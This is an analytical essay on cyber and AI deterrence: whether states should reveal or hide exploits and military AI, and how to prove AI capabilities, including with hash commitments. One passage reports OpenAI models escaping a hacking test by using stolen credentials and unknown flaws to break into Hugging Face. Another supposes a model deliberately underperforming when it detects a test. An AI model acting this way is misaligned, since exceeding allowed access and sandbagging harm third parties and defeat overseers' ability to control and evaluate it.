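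An example with invented numbers illustrates the danger. Two nuclear states, A and B, are in a dispute that each values at 10, and A would lose 100 in a nuclear strike by B. A has secretly sabotaged B's launch system and thinks B's weapons have only a 5 percent chance of working. A's expected loss from retaliation is therefore at most 0.05 × 100 = 5, less than the 10 it hopes to gain, so it stands firm. But B thinks its weapons are 90 percent reliable and that A faces an expected loss of up to 90. B expects A to back down, so it also stands firm.

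Each side is acting sensibly given what it believes, but they are heading for war. A could correct B's mistake by revealing the sabotage, but B might then repair its system, and A would lose its advantage. This is an especially dangerous form of Fearon's problem of private information, because the hidden fact concerns the weapon that both sides rely on to prevent war.

Other analysts have worried more that the target might discover the attack and launch its weapons before it loses control of them. Gartzke and Lindsay consider this plausible, but they point out that discovery could also persuade the target that it is weaker than it thought and should compromise. They see more danger in an attack that the target never notices.

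Gartzke and Lindsay use CANOPY WING, the alleged American program against Soviet command systems, to explain why the attacker also has a reason to act quickly. Disabling an enemy's command systems for a few hours achieves little unless the attacker also destroys the enemy's nuclear forces before those systems recover. The enemy would also learn from the attack and change its systems. A state with such a tool might therefore have only one chance to use it, as part of a massive first strike.

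There is some evidence that nuclear command systems are vulnerable. In 1979 an American military task group called the country's warning and communications systems "fragile". Someone also once mistakenly loaded a training tape into a live warning system, which produced a false report of a Soviet attack, but operators recognized the mistake. Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge that turning a technical weakness into a usable weapon is very difficult, and there is no public evidence that any state has secretly disabled another's nuclear forces.

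*Hacking Nuclear Stability* tested related ideas in wargames with 580 players. Players who learned that their own nuclear command was vulnerable did not rush to use nuclear weapons, but they were more inclined to automate launches or let lower-ranking commanders order them. The greater danger came from players who trusted their exploit against the other side too much and attacked its nuclear forces more aggressively. Players in a game don't face the consequences that real leaders would, but the results support the concern about a side that thinks it has a secret advantage. That advantage may not exist, since a state can't fully test such an exploit without risking discovery.

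### Whether a general reputation deters

A state might not need to reveal any particular tool if its rivals already believe it is good at hacking. Rivals can patch a flaw they learn about, but doing so doesn't reduce the state's skill. Stuxnet gave the United States a reputation for such skill, as did the NSA documents that the former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013. This approach resembles Israel's nuclear opacity, which also relies on leaks.

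Some governments are now openly adding to their reputations for cyber capability. In November 2026 General Sir Rob Magowan, who commands Britain's cyber forces, confirmed that they were conducting offensive operations. He wanted Russia, China, Iran and North Korea to understand that their own cyber operations would have consequences. In Newsweek's *The secret cyber attack war is coming into the open*, the former White House cyber official Jason Healey doubts that such warnings work. He argues that Stuxnet and the Snowden leaks left little doubt about American skill, yet attacks on the United States did not decline. In his view, these revelations pushed its rivals to catch up.

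China's behavior supports Healey's argument. Chinese hackers have broken into American telephone networks, the Treasury and infrastructure the military would need in a war. CSIS's *Why China Is Now a Peer Competitor to the United States* concludes that attempts at cyber deterrence have not lastingly changed what China does, and recommends moving away from the idea.

These cases show that a reputation for hacking skill does not stop spying or preparations for sabotage. They are weaker evidence on whether it discourages the most destructive attacks, such as a long blackout across the United States. No state has attempted one, but fear of bombs, missiles and sanctions could explain that just as well as fear of American hackers. China may also prefer to save its access to American networks for a war over Taiwan.

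Secrecy may not be the only reason that cyber threats deter poorly. A rival that expects to repair the damage within days may accept the risk even if it believes the attacker's claims about its skill. Bahrami and colleagues note that Ukraine quickly recovered from the cyberattacks that accompanied Russia's invasion in 2022. The Pentagon acknowledged in its 2023 cyber strategy that cyber capabilities have little deterrent effect if a state holds them in reserve or uses them alone.

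A reputation is also vague, so a rival doesn't know which of its systems are vulnerable or which actions would provoke an attack. The rival may become more careful in general, but that is a much weaker effect than deterring it from a particular step.

### What American officials said in 2026

American officials spoke unusually openly about cyber operations in 2026, though mostly about results. In January, after American forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, President Trump attributed a blackout in Caracas to American cyber power. According to GovConWire, Pentagon officials later described Cyber Command as one of the "first movers" in the war with Iran and said it had targeted Iranian communications networks. Trump and the Pentagon officials let rivals know that hackers had taken part in real operations, but did not explain how the hackers got in.

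The claim about the Caracas blackout is weak evidence of American cyber capabilities. Otto (2026), in *Pentagon cyber chief*, reports that experts thought a cyber operation might have contributed to the blackout, but that the physical attacks alone could explain it. If bombs would probably have caused the blackout anyway, a foreign government should hardly change its estimate of American cyber power. Venezuelan engineers who can examine the damaged systems may learn much more, including how to prevent another attack.

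In March the White House published a seven-page national cyber strategy that promised to use "the full suite" of defensive and offensive cyber operations. The strategy criticized earlier administrations for "ambiguous strategies", according to Washington Technology's *Trump's new cyber strategy details more offensive response to cyber threats* (2026). It also promised responses that would not be limited to cyberspace. Responses such as sanctions or air strikes avoid the problem of perishable tools, because a rival can't block them with a software update.

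But the strategy contained few specifics. CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?* notes that much of the plan for carrying it out is classified. The administration was open about its willingness to attack but kept its means secret, roughly as one would expect from Gartzke and Lindsay's argument.

The Pentagon prepared its own cyber strategy to turn these promises into military priorities. In early September, Defense One's *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* described three themes officials had outlined in advance: combining cyber operations with every other kind of warfare, gaining an advantage over adversaries, and reorganizing the cyber force. Military planners would consider attacking an enemy's computers alongside air strikes, as officials said they had done in Venezuela and Iran. Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's top civilian official for cyber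 policy, told senators in April that the resulting force would offer options to "deter conflict" as well as to win, according to AFCEA's *The Pentagon Is Working on Its Cyber Strategy and Action Plan*.

The advance outline has no rule for deciding which tools to reveal and focuses instead on having more of them ready to use. Sutton said in September that demand for cyber operations "far exceeds the supply we have". While tools are scarce, commanders have good reason not to lose one by revealing it as a warning.

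### How AI could make exploits replaceable

AI could ease this shortage by finding flaws and writing exploits much faster than people can. Bahrami and colleagues attribute many past limits on cyber operations to limited human capacity, including the time a team needs to rebuild its tools after using them. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models found a way onto the internet during a test of their hacking skills. The models combined stolen credentials with previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, because this helped them complete the test.

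A simple formula shows why speed affects the choice between revealing and hiding an exploit:

usable exploits = *f* × *T*

A state's stock of usable exploits eventually levels off at about *fT*, where *f* is the number of new exploits it produces each month and *T* is the average number of months each one remains usable. If a human team finds one exploit every two months and each lasts two years, the state will have about 12 at any time and will need two months to replace one it reveals. If an AI system finds ten a month, the state can replace a lost exploit in about three days. If exploits still last two years, its stock will eventually grow to 240. In Green and Long's terms, AI makes each exploit less unique, so the state loses less by using one as a warning.

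If an AI system can keep finding new exploits, the secret most worth protecting would be the system itself, including the model, the software that directs it and the list of targets it is searching. A patch closes one flaw but does not stop the system from finding another. A state could show its rival a flaw, let the rival fix it and reveal a new one the following month. Repeated disclosures would be hard to fake and would suggest that the state could find more. The rival could also run a similar model on its own networks. If the rival found many flaws this way, it would have good reason to take the threat seriously.

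China has already made exploits easier to replace by having large numbers of people look for flaws. CSIS describes a network of private companies that do this work, and laws that require companies to report what they find to the state. It thinks this system can rebuild China's capabilities faster than the United States can disrupt them. Models such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding flaws, could give other countries a similar ability with far fewer people. The NSA's deputy director said in August 2026 that his agency wanted access to "all the models".

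An attacker that can switch methods quickly is also harder to stop. In July 2026 CSIS ran a wargame in which members of Congress defended the United States against an AI agent playing China during a crisis over Taiwan. The agent first attacked ports. As the Americans changed their defenses, it looked for targets they had left exposed among the software and companies that move military cargo. But the players only distributed tokens among possible targets, so the game did not show that an AI system could build real tools at that speed.

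Equally fast patching could cancel much of the attacker's gain. In the example above, if defenders also use AI and cut the average life of an exploit from two years to 1.2 months, the attacker's stock falls from 240 back to 12. If exploits last only half a month, the stock falls to 5, fewer than the human team had. Rivals using similar models may also find the same flaws, and well-tested software may eventually have few flaws left to find.

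But finding a flaw is only the first step in fixing it. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft issued the patch that would have stopped it. Many power stations, factories and weapons run old software that their owners can't easily update. Faster patching will probably protect phones and cloud services well before it protects this equipment, so the targets that matter most in a war may stay vulnerable the longest.

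AI may also help less with replacing a lost foothold in a network than with replacing a lost exploit. A plan like Nitro Zeus depends on access that hackers have built up inside particular networks over years. Some military networks have no connection to the internet, so an attacker may need a spy or a compromised supplier to reach them. If a threat leads the target to remove the attacker from such a network, a new exploit will not immediately restore that access.

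Speed can also make an attack less reliable. The political scientist Lennart Maschmeyer argues that hackers usually have to trade off speed, intensity and control against one another. Bahrami and colleagues, who cite him, think AI will weaken this trade-off, but a state that builds a weapon in three days has little time to check that it will work or stay within its target. NotPetya's spread beyond Ukraine shows how much damage a loss of control can do.

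Relying on one system to produce exploits would also make theft more damaging. The Shadow Brokers released a limited set of tools, and software companies could patch the flaws those tools used. A thief who copied an AI model that finds flaws could keep producing new exploits long after the owner discovered the theft.

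## What an AI program can show, hide and prove

A government that wanted to deter a rival with an AI system for finding software flaws would first have to convince the rival that the system works. The difficulty depends partly on observability, which is how well a rival can judge the program's state and progress from outside. Some parts of an AI program are much easier to observe than others.

| Part of the program | What a rival can often learn | What usually stays hidden |
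|---|---|---|
| **Data centers and power** | Location, size, electricity supply | Which models run there |
| **Chip purchases** | Sales figures, customs records | Smuggled chips, and how the owner uses the rest |
| **Staff** | Publications, hiring, departures | What people are working on now |
| **Algorithms** | Published methods | The newest unpublished ones |
| **Model weights** | How released models behave | The weights themselves, and unreleased models |
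| **Test results** | Scores the owner publishes | Failures, and scores of internal models |
| **Military integration** | Contracts, budgets, exercises | What the model does in operations |

Data centers are the easiest part to see. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, points out that an agreement could also require their operators to hand over records of how they used their chips. Even without such records, an analyst can make a rough estimate. Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts and each chip, with its share of the cooling and other equipment, needs 1.4 kilowatts. The site then holds about 70,000 chips. If each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and training uses 40 percent of that, a 90-day training run could use up to

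70,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁶ operations.

This is the most computing the site could have done in those 90 days. The analyst still can't tell whether the owner trained one large model, trained ten small ones or used the computers to answer customers' questions. A better algorithm also gets more out of the same computation, and satellite images can't show which algorithm the owner used. The weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves, fit on a few storage drives.

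The public sees military integration of AI mainly through contracts. By early March 2026 it was known that OpenAI would supply models for classified networks and that the Defense Department had cut its use of Anthropic's Claude, as Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grow* (2026) reported. Contracts identify the supplier but not what the models are used for. Pozniak and Sania (2026), in *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap*, explain that states have strategic reasons to conceal the tasks, data and tests involved, and their suppliers have commercial reasons to do the same. They conclude that the most consequential uses are the least visible.

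### The gap between internal and public models

Public comparisons of national AI strength mostly use released models. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. It also finds that open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months since January 2026. But Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* says the true gap between open and closed models is probably larger, because leading companies do not always release their best models.

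Estimates of how much AI developers hold back vary in date and quality. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed that a new capability typically exists for three to nine months before the public hears of it. The guess appears in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, an undated essay published after the group's April 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for months.

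In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it was using an unreleased "Model 2" heavily for its own work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company found Model 2 noticeably better than Mythos 5, its top model, though the improvement was smaller than the one Mythos had brought earlier in the year. On a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8 percent and Mythos 5 scored 50.3 percent, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The disclosure described the situation on July 15, so its information was a month old when it appeared.

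The strongest claim appears in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 24, 2026). More than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates at the two companies described unreleased models as far more powerful than the public ones. The sources are anonymous, and their claim includes no figure. But both companies had already shown some of what their internal models could do, including a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years.

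These estimates can't be averaged, because one is in months, another is a comparison of test scores and the latest is a judgment by insiders. But they all imply that a rival who judges the leading companies only by their released models will underestimate them. A rival with good spies may avoid that mistake. The AI Futures Project notes that the Manhattan Project kept the atomic bomb secret from most of Congress but not from the Soviet Union, and expects the Chinese government to learn of American advances before the American public does.

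### Why AI is harder to brandish than a missile

Only a few properties of a missile matter to an enemy, such as its range, accuracy and payload, and a test flight can show some of them. Lonergan argued in November 2025 that signaling strength by revealing or brandishing AI is especially hard because AI is opaque and states have incentives to keep it secret.

AI capabilities are hard to demonstrate partly because AI is general-purpose. Lonergan separates its military uses into intelligence analysis, decision support, weapons such as drones, and cyber operations, and expects each to raise its own problems for deterrence. A model that writes excellent exploits may be poor at steering a drone through jamming, so a state that demonstrates one use leaves its rival uncertain about the others.

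The owner may not know how good its system is either. Engineers often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, which makes its behavior in untested conditions hard to predict. Ordinary tests are also becoming too easy to measure progress. Anthropic said in August 2026 that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found a similar problem in Anthropic's February 2026 report. Most of the company's tests of autonomous work had become too easy, so it had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge whether its Opus 4.6 model could automate research. A government in this position could overstate its system's abilities in good faith or fail to notice them.

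The value of military AI also depends on the forces using it. Lonergan cites Avi Goldfarb and Jon Lindsay, who expect AI to be most useful for organization, planning and logistics, but not to replace human judgment in the confusion of war. Commanders have to trust the system, soldiers have to train with it, and someone has to supply it with current data. A rival convinced that a model is highly capable may still doubt that the army can use it.

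A convincing display can weaken deterrence. Lonergan notes that autonomous weapons might make a threat more believable, but a rival may then doubt that anyone could call off the weapons if it complied.

Lonergan's argument applies less well to cyber operations, where an exploit either opens a system or does not. Its owner can test it on a copy of the software, so AI's use in these operations is easier to measure than most other uses.

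### Ways to prove a capability

A good AI demonstration, like a nuclear test, is hard to fake, is easy for the rival to check, and gives little help to anyone trying to copy or counter the capability. The main kinds of demonstration meet these conditions to different degrees.

| Demonstration | What rivals learn | How a state could fake or inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| **Benchmark score** | A number, and little about how the model works | Train on the questions, or publish only the good scores |
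| **Public contest** | Performance on new tasks on a known date | Give secret human help, or enter many systems and publicize one |
| **Solved scientific problem** | The answer, and sometimes the method | Credit the AI with human work, or hide the failures |
| **Battlefield use** | Effects the target can study, and sometimes the tool itself | Credit the AI with what people or ordinary weapons did |
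| **Outside evaluation** | Whatever the evaluator sees and passes on | Supply a different model, or pick a friendly evaluator |

Benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models, are cheap to run and reveal almost no secrets. They are also weak evidence, because the questions can leak into a model's training data. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on tests with private questions, and finds that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Private questions are harder to cheat on, but a foreign government has to trust whoever holds them.

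Contests reduce the risk of leaked questions because the organizers write new ones. In 2025 Google DeepMind had the Mathematical Olympiad's coordinators grade its entry, while OpenAI used former medalists. Both reported the same score, but a skeptic had more reason to accept DeepMind's because the organizers had graded it. Contests also have rules and time limits that an enemy would not follow.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) explains that Anthropic's researchers tested the model on zero-days, or previously unknown flaws, because the training data could not contain the answers. When they gave the model known flaws in Linux, it sometimes referred to attack instructions that others had already published.

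Anthropic applied the same approach to cryptography in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) presents an attack that greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and a better attack on a simplified form of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the company released technical papers and materials for reproducing the results. Other cryptographers could therefore check the attacks, but not Anthropic's statement that the model had largely done the research itself, with people supplying the direction, computing power and extensive verification.

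Battlefield use is the most realistic test of an AI system, but many other things affect the outcome. If an army uses AI to choose targets and wins a battle, a rival cannot easily tell how much of the win was due to the model rather than good intelligence, skilled pilots or a weak opponent. For the same reason, the Caracas blackout is poor evidence of American cyber power.

An outside evaluator can examine a model that the public never sees and report only a conclusion. This protects secrets well, but a rival has to trust the evaluator. Beijing has little reason to trust an American organization that depends on American companies for access. Beijing would also need assurance that the tested model is the one the armed forces use.

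### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

In October 2026 Anthropic published a result that outsiders could check almost immediately. It concerned a set of elliptic curves that the American standards agency NIST had published in 2000. Elliptic curves are mathematical objects that help secure much of the web. Each curve in the set comes with a long number called a seed, from which anyone can calculate part of the curve. The NSA had supplied the seeds without explaining their origin, and some people suspected that it had chosen them to hide a weakness. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) retells the usual story, in which an NSA employee made the seeds from a joke phrase that he later forgot.

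An Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning that story, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes (Faridi (2026), *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds*). The seeds came from an ordinary random number generator that someone had started with the computer's clock time.

The answer for the widely used curve P-256 can be checked by starting the generator with the number 871,696,354, which represents a moment early on August 16, 1997. The 1,842nd seed the generator produces is the published one. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had announced a bounty for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own version of the program and confirmed the result, as he describes in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (2026).

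A coincidence is practically impossible. There are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible seeds. Starting the generator at every second of 1997 and 1998 and taking the first 10,000 seeds each time would produce about 6 × 10¹¹ of them. The chance that an unrelated seed would be among those is roughly 4 × 10⁻³⁷. Valsorda could not explain why the NSA published only about half of the seeds that seem to qualify, but this does not put the seeds' origin in doubt.

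Outsiders set the problem, so Anthropic could not have designed an easy one. Unlike a zero-day, the answer was also a harmless proof, because it gave attackers nothing to use and made a hidden weakness in the curves much less plausible.

But checking the answer does not reveal how the company found it. Outsiders have only Anthropic's word that a model did the work, and for how long it took and how little help it had. There is no sign that the company misled anyone, but a defense ministry that saw a rival government announce a similar feat would have to consider whether a retired official had supplied the answer. It would also not know how many other problems the model had tried and failed to solve. And reconstructing a program from 1997 is a very different task from breaking into a military network.

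### Proving a stock of zero-days by opening a few

A state can prove something about a large collection of secrets by letting its rival inspect a small random part of it. The method relies on a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. Nobody can work back from the string to the file or find a second file that gives the same string, so publishing the string commits the owner to the file without revealing it.

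A state could, for example, say it has 1,000 zero-days and publish a commitment to each one. Its rival would pick 20 at random, and the state would disclose those 20 files. The rival would recalculate the hashes to confirm that the files are the original ones, then test each flaw on real software.

Suppose all 20 are real. If *p* is the share of the whole collection that is real, the chance of this result is about *p*²⁰. That chance is below 5 percent when *p* is below about 0.86, so the rival can be 95 percent confident that at least about 86 percent of the flaws are real. A state with only 500 real flaws would pass less than once in a million tries. The proof uses up the 20 flaws tested, which are 2 percent of the collection.

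To support a claim that 95 percent of the files are real, the state would have to open about 57 without a failure. For 99 percent, it would have to open about 258, more than a quarter of the collection.

The calculation assumes that:

- the state publishes the full list before the draw and cannot influence which files the rival picks
- it opens every file picked, and a refusal counts as a failure
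- the 1,000 files describe different flaws
- both sides agree beforehand on what counts as a real zero-day
- each file includes some random text, so that the rival can't test guesses about its contents against the published hash

Even then, the rival learns only about the stock on the day of the draw. It does not learn whether the remaining flaws are in software that its own forces use, or whether the state has access to the networks it would need to attack. The proof also can't show that an AI system found the flaws, since the state might have bought them or collected them over many years. The state may also lose more than 2 percent of its stock, because the rival could learn from the 20 examples where to look for similar mistakes.

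Anthropic's April 2026 report on Mythos Preview used commitments of this kind. More than 99 percent of the flaws the company had found were still unpatched, so it could not describe them safely. Carlini and colleagues instead published 15 hashes of reports and working attacks, and promised to release each document once disclosure was complete. They acknowledged that a hash alone proves nothing about a file's contents, which "could be empty". Nobody outside the company picked files at random, so the 86 percent calculation does not apply.

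Anthropic later extended the method, and its disclosure dashboard (2026) listed 7,349 commitments on November 2, 2026. By then, outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of its models' findings and confirmed that 94.2 percent were real. These reviews are much better evidence than the hashes alone, although Anthropic hired the firms, and the sample was not random because the company prioritized more serious findings.

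According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the dashboard's November update lowered several totals after the company discovered that many reported findings were duplicates. A state that counted its zero-days just as honestly could also overstate its total by including duplicates.

Anthropic loses little by opening a file, because it wants the software's maintainers to fix the flaw. A state that keeps zero-days as weapons loses one each time it opens a file, so it gives up more to send the signal and has a reason to keep the sample small.

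### Why absence is harder to prove

A state can prove that it has a zero-day exploit by demonstrating one, but it can't prove that it has none, however many files it opens, because it might have left some out. Saddam Hussein had a similar problem proving that he no longer had weapons he had already destroyed.

A search that finds nothing is useful evidence only if it would probably have found a violation had there been one. Suppose a government thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its rival is secretly training a banned model, and that an inspection would find such a project 30 percent of the time. If the inspectors find nothing, the government should lower its estimate only to about 41 percent. If the inspection would find a real project 95 percent of the time, the same result should lower the estimate to about 5 percent.

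Testing a model has the same weakness. If the model fails to write an exploit, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have asked in the wrong way. The developer may have added restrictions that it can remove later. The model may also have noticed the test and performed badly on purpose.

Daley draws a warning from the 1963 negotiations over a nuclear test ban. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the two sides discussed inspections. Nikita Khrushchev had offered three a year, and the United States wanted seven. Each government was deciding how much doubt it could accept and how much spying it would permit. They could not agree on inspections, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

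Daley considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size. Operators would keep records that are hard to alter, and chips could confirm how their owners had used them without exposing the details of the training. But inspectors who see enough to confirm compliance may also learn things that would help their own side. Better AI tools could find both more violations and more secrets in the same records.

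A limit on computing power is still easier to verify than a limit on ability. If a country clearly lacks the chips to train a frontier model, others can be fairly sure that it has not trained one from scratch, but it could have one anyway if it stole the weights or trained on the outputs of someone else's model.

### Distillation as a cost of display

Showing a model publicly can help others build their own. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a strong "teacher" model and trains a weaker "student" model on the answers. This can work even when the teacher's weights are secret, because the developer needs only the answers. Elbaum (2026) warns in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that rivals can use distillation to erode an American military advantage without breaking into any military system.

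He cites a 2023 Stanford project that spent about $600 to give a small model much of a stronger model's skill at following instructions. That figure understates the cost of copying because it excludes the main training of the small model, which came from Meta. Elbaum puts the cost of that training at $82,000. Frontier models cost far more to train, and a model trained to copy another usually picks up its common abilities more easily than its rare ones.

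Elbaum considers distillation a major reason Chinese models have been catching up. On Arena, a leaderboard based on users' preferences, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 17 percent in 2023 to 2.7 percent in 2026. But the scores don't show how much of that gain came from copying and how much from China's own research, and users may not notice differences that matter on hard problems. Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag at seven months, which suggests a larger American lead.

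The risk from distillation depends on how much of the model's output a demonstration exposes. A benchmark score gives a copier no answers to train on, the solution to the seeds puzzle gave one, and a public release can supply millions. A state that only wants to prove what a model can do should therefore prefer a few striking results to public access, but the companies that build the models earn money from that access.

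Elbaum proposes that the Pentagon place liaison officers in AI companies to learn of breakthroughs early and arrange a period of exclusive military use before public release. This would give the armed forces a head start over anyone who plans to copy the model. But it would do little to deter rivals during that period unless the government also told them something about what it had.

### Choosing how to reveal and through whom

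CSET's *Decoding Intentions* argues that policymakers should consider how to reveal a capability, and through which channel, as well as whether to reveal it. It describes four ways to make a signal about AI costly:

- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break, such as a promise to test models before using them.
- **Sunk costs** are expenses the state pays at the start and can't recover, such as building large test facilities.
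- **Installment costs** come due over time, as when a government agrees to continuing checks on the chips in its data centers.
- **Reducible costs** also come at the start, but the state can earn them back later. An example is investment in models whose reasoning people can follow more easily.

Like most of the signals on Fearon's list, these show intentions better than abilities, but some can support a claim about capability. For example, if a government has spent heavily on realistic test ranges, a rival has more reason to think that the government knows how its systems perform.

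The choice of channel affects who learns what. A private demonstration for a rival's officials does not help other countries copy the capability, but it also does not reassure allies. A public announcement can do harm by reaching audiences the government did not mean to address. CSET's example is American statements about democratic AI, which can offend partners who do not share democratic values and invite accusations of hypocrisy.

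When companies announce what their AI can do, it is harder to tell who the message is for. In September 2026 OpenAI said that its upcoming Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability, and that at first only trusted testers would be able to use the strongest of these abilities. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) describes OpenAI and Anthropic as trying to impress investors before selling shares to the public while assuring governments that their models were safe.

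CSET finds that compatible messages from government and company leaders make a commitment more believable, but officials may misread them if they don't understand the technology. It recommends practicing such signals in exercises and discussing them with allies and rivals, so each side knows what the other means before a crisis begins.

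## What governments now show and hide of their military AI

Robert Work said in 2016 that the Pentagon would "reveal for deterrence" and "conceal for war-fighting advantage". He was already counting on AI to keep the United States ahead of Russia and China. He was promoting the third offset strategy, which Pellerin described in *Work* (2016). The United States would offset its rivals' strengths with better technology, including deep-learning software and pilotless aircraft, rather than match them tank for tank. It had done the same with tactical nuclear weapons in the 1950s and with precision-guided weapons from the 1970s.

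Work applied his rule to the budget. In late 2015 he planned to publish the strategy's details, except the secret part, in the next budget request, according to Breaking Defense's *We'll Unveil Third Offset Details In FY17 Budget, Except The Black Part* (2015). Green and Long quote him later explaining that the Pentagon kept quiet about many items in the budget so that it would still have them if deterrence failed. The Pentagon could follow this rule by revealing one program and hiding another, but it tried to reveal and hide a single drone program, Replicator, at the same time.

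### Replicator's public goal and secret drones

Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, announced Replicator on August 28, 2023. She promised the Pentagon would field thousands of autonomous drones within 18 to 24 months to counter China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The drones would be "attritable", meaning cheap enough that commanders could afford to lose them. *Move Fast and Scale*, a 2026 history by Hicks and her former speechwriter, Sherman, explains that the team drafted a press release before it had chosen any drones. Intelligence experts advised on how to phrase the message for the Chinese military and other audiences.

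The Replicator team decided to be open about the program's purpose and deadline, but to weigh the risks before releasing details. Hicks approved the first group of drones in December 2023. The public learned of the group in May 2024, a few weeks before deliveries began, and was told the name of only one of its several systems. Meanwhile, officials wrote rules on what to classify and checked companies' cyber defenses before confirming their involvement. A spokesman told DefenseScoop that secrecy would keep adversaries from developing countermeasures before the drones were in use (*Pentagon prepares to issue new classification rules for Replicator*). In November 2024, the Department of Defense named several more drones but kept others secret, including long-range strike weapons and uncrewed vessels.

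The Pentagon and Congress also disguised the 2024 funding by spreading it over many budget lines. They did not identify the lines because doing so would have shown which kinds of drones the Pentagon was buying first. The budget law gave only a total of "more than $200,000,000", which Hicks and Sherman say was less than the real figure. Hicks did reveal that the whole program would cost about $1 billion over two years.

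Hicks explained her caution in January 2025, shortly before leaving office. She called the Chinese "talented fast followers" and said that "a long-term investment can only be revealed once", as Olay reports in *Hicks Outlines Plan Tied to Strategic Competition With China*.

Within days of the announcement, Chinese state television broadcast a segment on Replicator in which a hologram of Hicks stood beside the presenter. Later Chinese coverage called the program "wishful thinking" and "a fantasy". The coverage is good evidence that the announcement reached Beijing, but not that it deterred anyone, since state media would probably have mocked the program whether or not Chinese commanders took it seriously.

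Hicks set a public deadline, which made her promise embarrassing to break and should have made it more believable. But the Pentagon keeps the number of drones it fielded secret, so it can avoid some of that embarrassment. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the Pentagon seems to have fielded only hundreds by August 2025. Hicks and Sherman cite a former official who said thousands more were on order, but they had left the government by then and can't say whether it met the goal.

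The number of drones matters a great deal. Suppose a Chinese warship can shoot down 100 drones before it runs out of ammunition. An attack by 80 would probably fail, but 800 could overwhelm the ship. A Chinese planner who knows what the drones are for but not how many exist can't tell which attack to expect. He may prepare for the larger one, as the Pentagon would like, or he may conclude that the US has few drones because it would have shown them if it had thousands.

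### What the Pentagon advertised in 2026

In 2026 the Pentagon was open about its ambitions for AI, its deals with companies and its plans to reorganize. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the ambitions in a January 9 strategy memo for what the Trump administration calls the Department of War (2026). He ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". The memo lists seven projects, including drone swarms, AI agents that help plan and run battles, and a system for turning intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". Another, Project Grant, is supposed to replace "static postures and speculation" in deterrence with "dynamic pressure" whose results officials can interpret, but the memo doesn't explain what that means in practice.

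A rival can learn more from one of Hegseth's instructions than from the slogans. He wants the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. If it meets this target, a foreign government can test a public model and assume that American officers will soon have something at least as good. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight leading AI companies to put their systems on its classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). These agreements make the target more believable because the companies have to commit engineers and equipment to the work.

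Renaming AI is a much weaker signal. President Trump ordered federal agencies on September 29 to call AI "super intelligence" (White House, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, 2026). He gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, 2026). AI researchers normally use the word for hypothetical systems far more capable than people. Some experts told Terrill that the official use is more aspirational than accurate (*What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026).

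On November 13 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Its head, Cameron Stanley, called the change "a clear signal of where the Department of War is going" and said the office had "moved beyond experimental prototypes". But the office's programs and contracts continued as before (Newsroom America, *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office*, 2026). Any government can rename an office, whether its AI is good or bad, so the new name gives rivals no reason to change their estimate of the Pentagon's AI.

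The renaming may have had more to do with American politics than with China. Political Wire's *Trump Signs Order Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes Politico describing the order as an attempt to rebrand the technology as critics called for limits on its development.

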